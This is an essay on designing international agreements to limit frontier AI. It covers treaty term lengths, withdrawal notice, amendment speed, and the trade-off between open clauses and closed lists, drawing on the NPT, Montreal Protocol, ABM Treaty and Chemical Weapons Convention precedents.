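The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states uncertain about how an agreement will distribute its benefits tend to give it a limited term, so that they can learn from experience and then renegotiate. One of her cases is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. In 1995 its members, who by then had a much better idea of its effects, extended it indefinitely.

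The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, makes it easier to tighten an existing limit than to add a chemical. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds majority, and the change binds everyone without new ratifications. Adding a chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. When governments restricted the original chemicals, industry switched to substitutes called HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but heat the climate. Two island states proposed adding HFCs in 2009. Members agreed in 2016, and the amendment came into force in 2019. An AI treaty with the same rules could lower an existing cap quickly but might take a decade to add a new domain.

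*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fullest study of flexibility in AI agreements, examines when states should relax a limit on training computation. Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most only set out how an unhappy member could leave. Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly, because developers can spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research tracks the danger more accurately but is harder to judge.

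Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. Finke notes that 28 percent of the 86 agreements studied by Koremenos and Allison Nau had shorter notice periods.

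The reasoning behind the notice period can be adapted to narrow tools. Notice should last long enough for the remaining members to catch up. Four months is ample if they need only to train a model, but far too short if they must first collect years of sonar recordings. A treaty might therefore need different notice periods for different domains.

These timetables are slow compared with AI progress, so an amendment proposed while the tools are harmless could take effect after they have become dangerous. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the 600-day Novichok procedure lasted almost three times as long as that lead. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of six in 600 days. The increase in cyberattack skill that Britain's AI Security Institute measured took about two years.

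The emergency powers in the superintelligence draft would shorten the delay, but a lasting change would still need American and Chinese approval. Neither government is likely to approve a restriction on a tool that it alone possesses. The powers would work better against dangers that both governments fear, or against tools that belong to somebody else.

### Disputes over what counts as a breach

The main objection to open wording is that it covers more but gives up agreement on what counts as a breach. Scharre and Lamberth consider clear lines essential to arms control and warn that states may slide from an ambiguous agreement into widespread use. Each government needs to know what its rival expects of it. If one thinks the launcher tracker is forbidden and the other thinks it is ordinary reconnaissance, both can believe they are complying while each accuses the other of cheating. A closed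 list drafted in good faith at least avoids that dispute, even if it omits the tracker.

Governments can also exploit vague wording. A state that wanted to keep its tracker could exaggerate its usefulness for disaster relief, and only that state would know how often rescue teams used it. Its rival could accuse it of cheating whenever the rival wanted an excuse to leave the treaty.

One reply is that a clear rule can also be broad. Scharre and Lamberth's example of a clear rule is "no gas", which is much broader than the 1899 rule about projectiles and easier to understand. Their evidence favours simple rules, and some broad rules are simple, such as "No AI may order a nuclear launch". But soldiers can recognise gas when they are exposed to it, whereas applying a rule against AI that endangers a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would require judging what a program could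 do in a war that nobody has fought.

Precise numbers do not prevent disputes either. In early 1963, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over computation limits, for example about when better algorithms have made an agreed threshold obsolete. Daley considers computation reasonable to monitor for now, because a large training run is a visible industrial event, but not permanently, since models can gain new abilities from more computation after training.

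Daley's analysis also exposes a weakness in open clauses. Doubts about compliance lead a government to demand more access, and more access gives its inspectors more opportunities to spy. The other side then restricts what it reveals, which increases the doubts. An open clause would create more initial doubt than a numerical limit, because inspectors would have to examine what systems are for. An inspector who wanted to know whether a tracker was for hiding launchers or finding them would need to see some of the most secret data a country has.

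The ABM dispute suggests that an ambiguous clause can be better than none. If the treaty had covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, Nunn would have had no legal basis for opposing laser tests. Because the wording was ambiguous, American senators could dispute its meaning, and the result was several years of restraint. That restraint depended on Congress's power to withhold money from the president. China's government faces no such opposition, so an ambiguous clause might restrain the United States more than China. American officials would be right to consider that before signing one.

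The strongest reply is to combine the designs, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, with an open clause to define what is forbidden and a list to direct the inspectors. Members could add entries by a two-thirds majority, and a disputed tool could stay out of service until they agreed, as lasers did under the ABM Treaty. The list would give the clause some settled content, and omitting a domain would no longer make it lawful. A launcher tracker would be illegal from the start, even if nobody had thought of it. But inspectors would have no routine reason to look for it until it was listed, and it could run on a few chips in a building they never visited.
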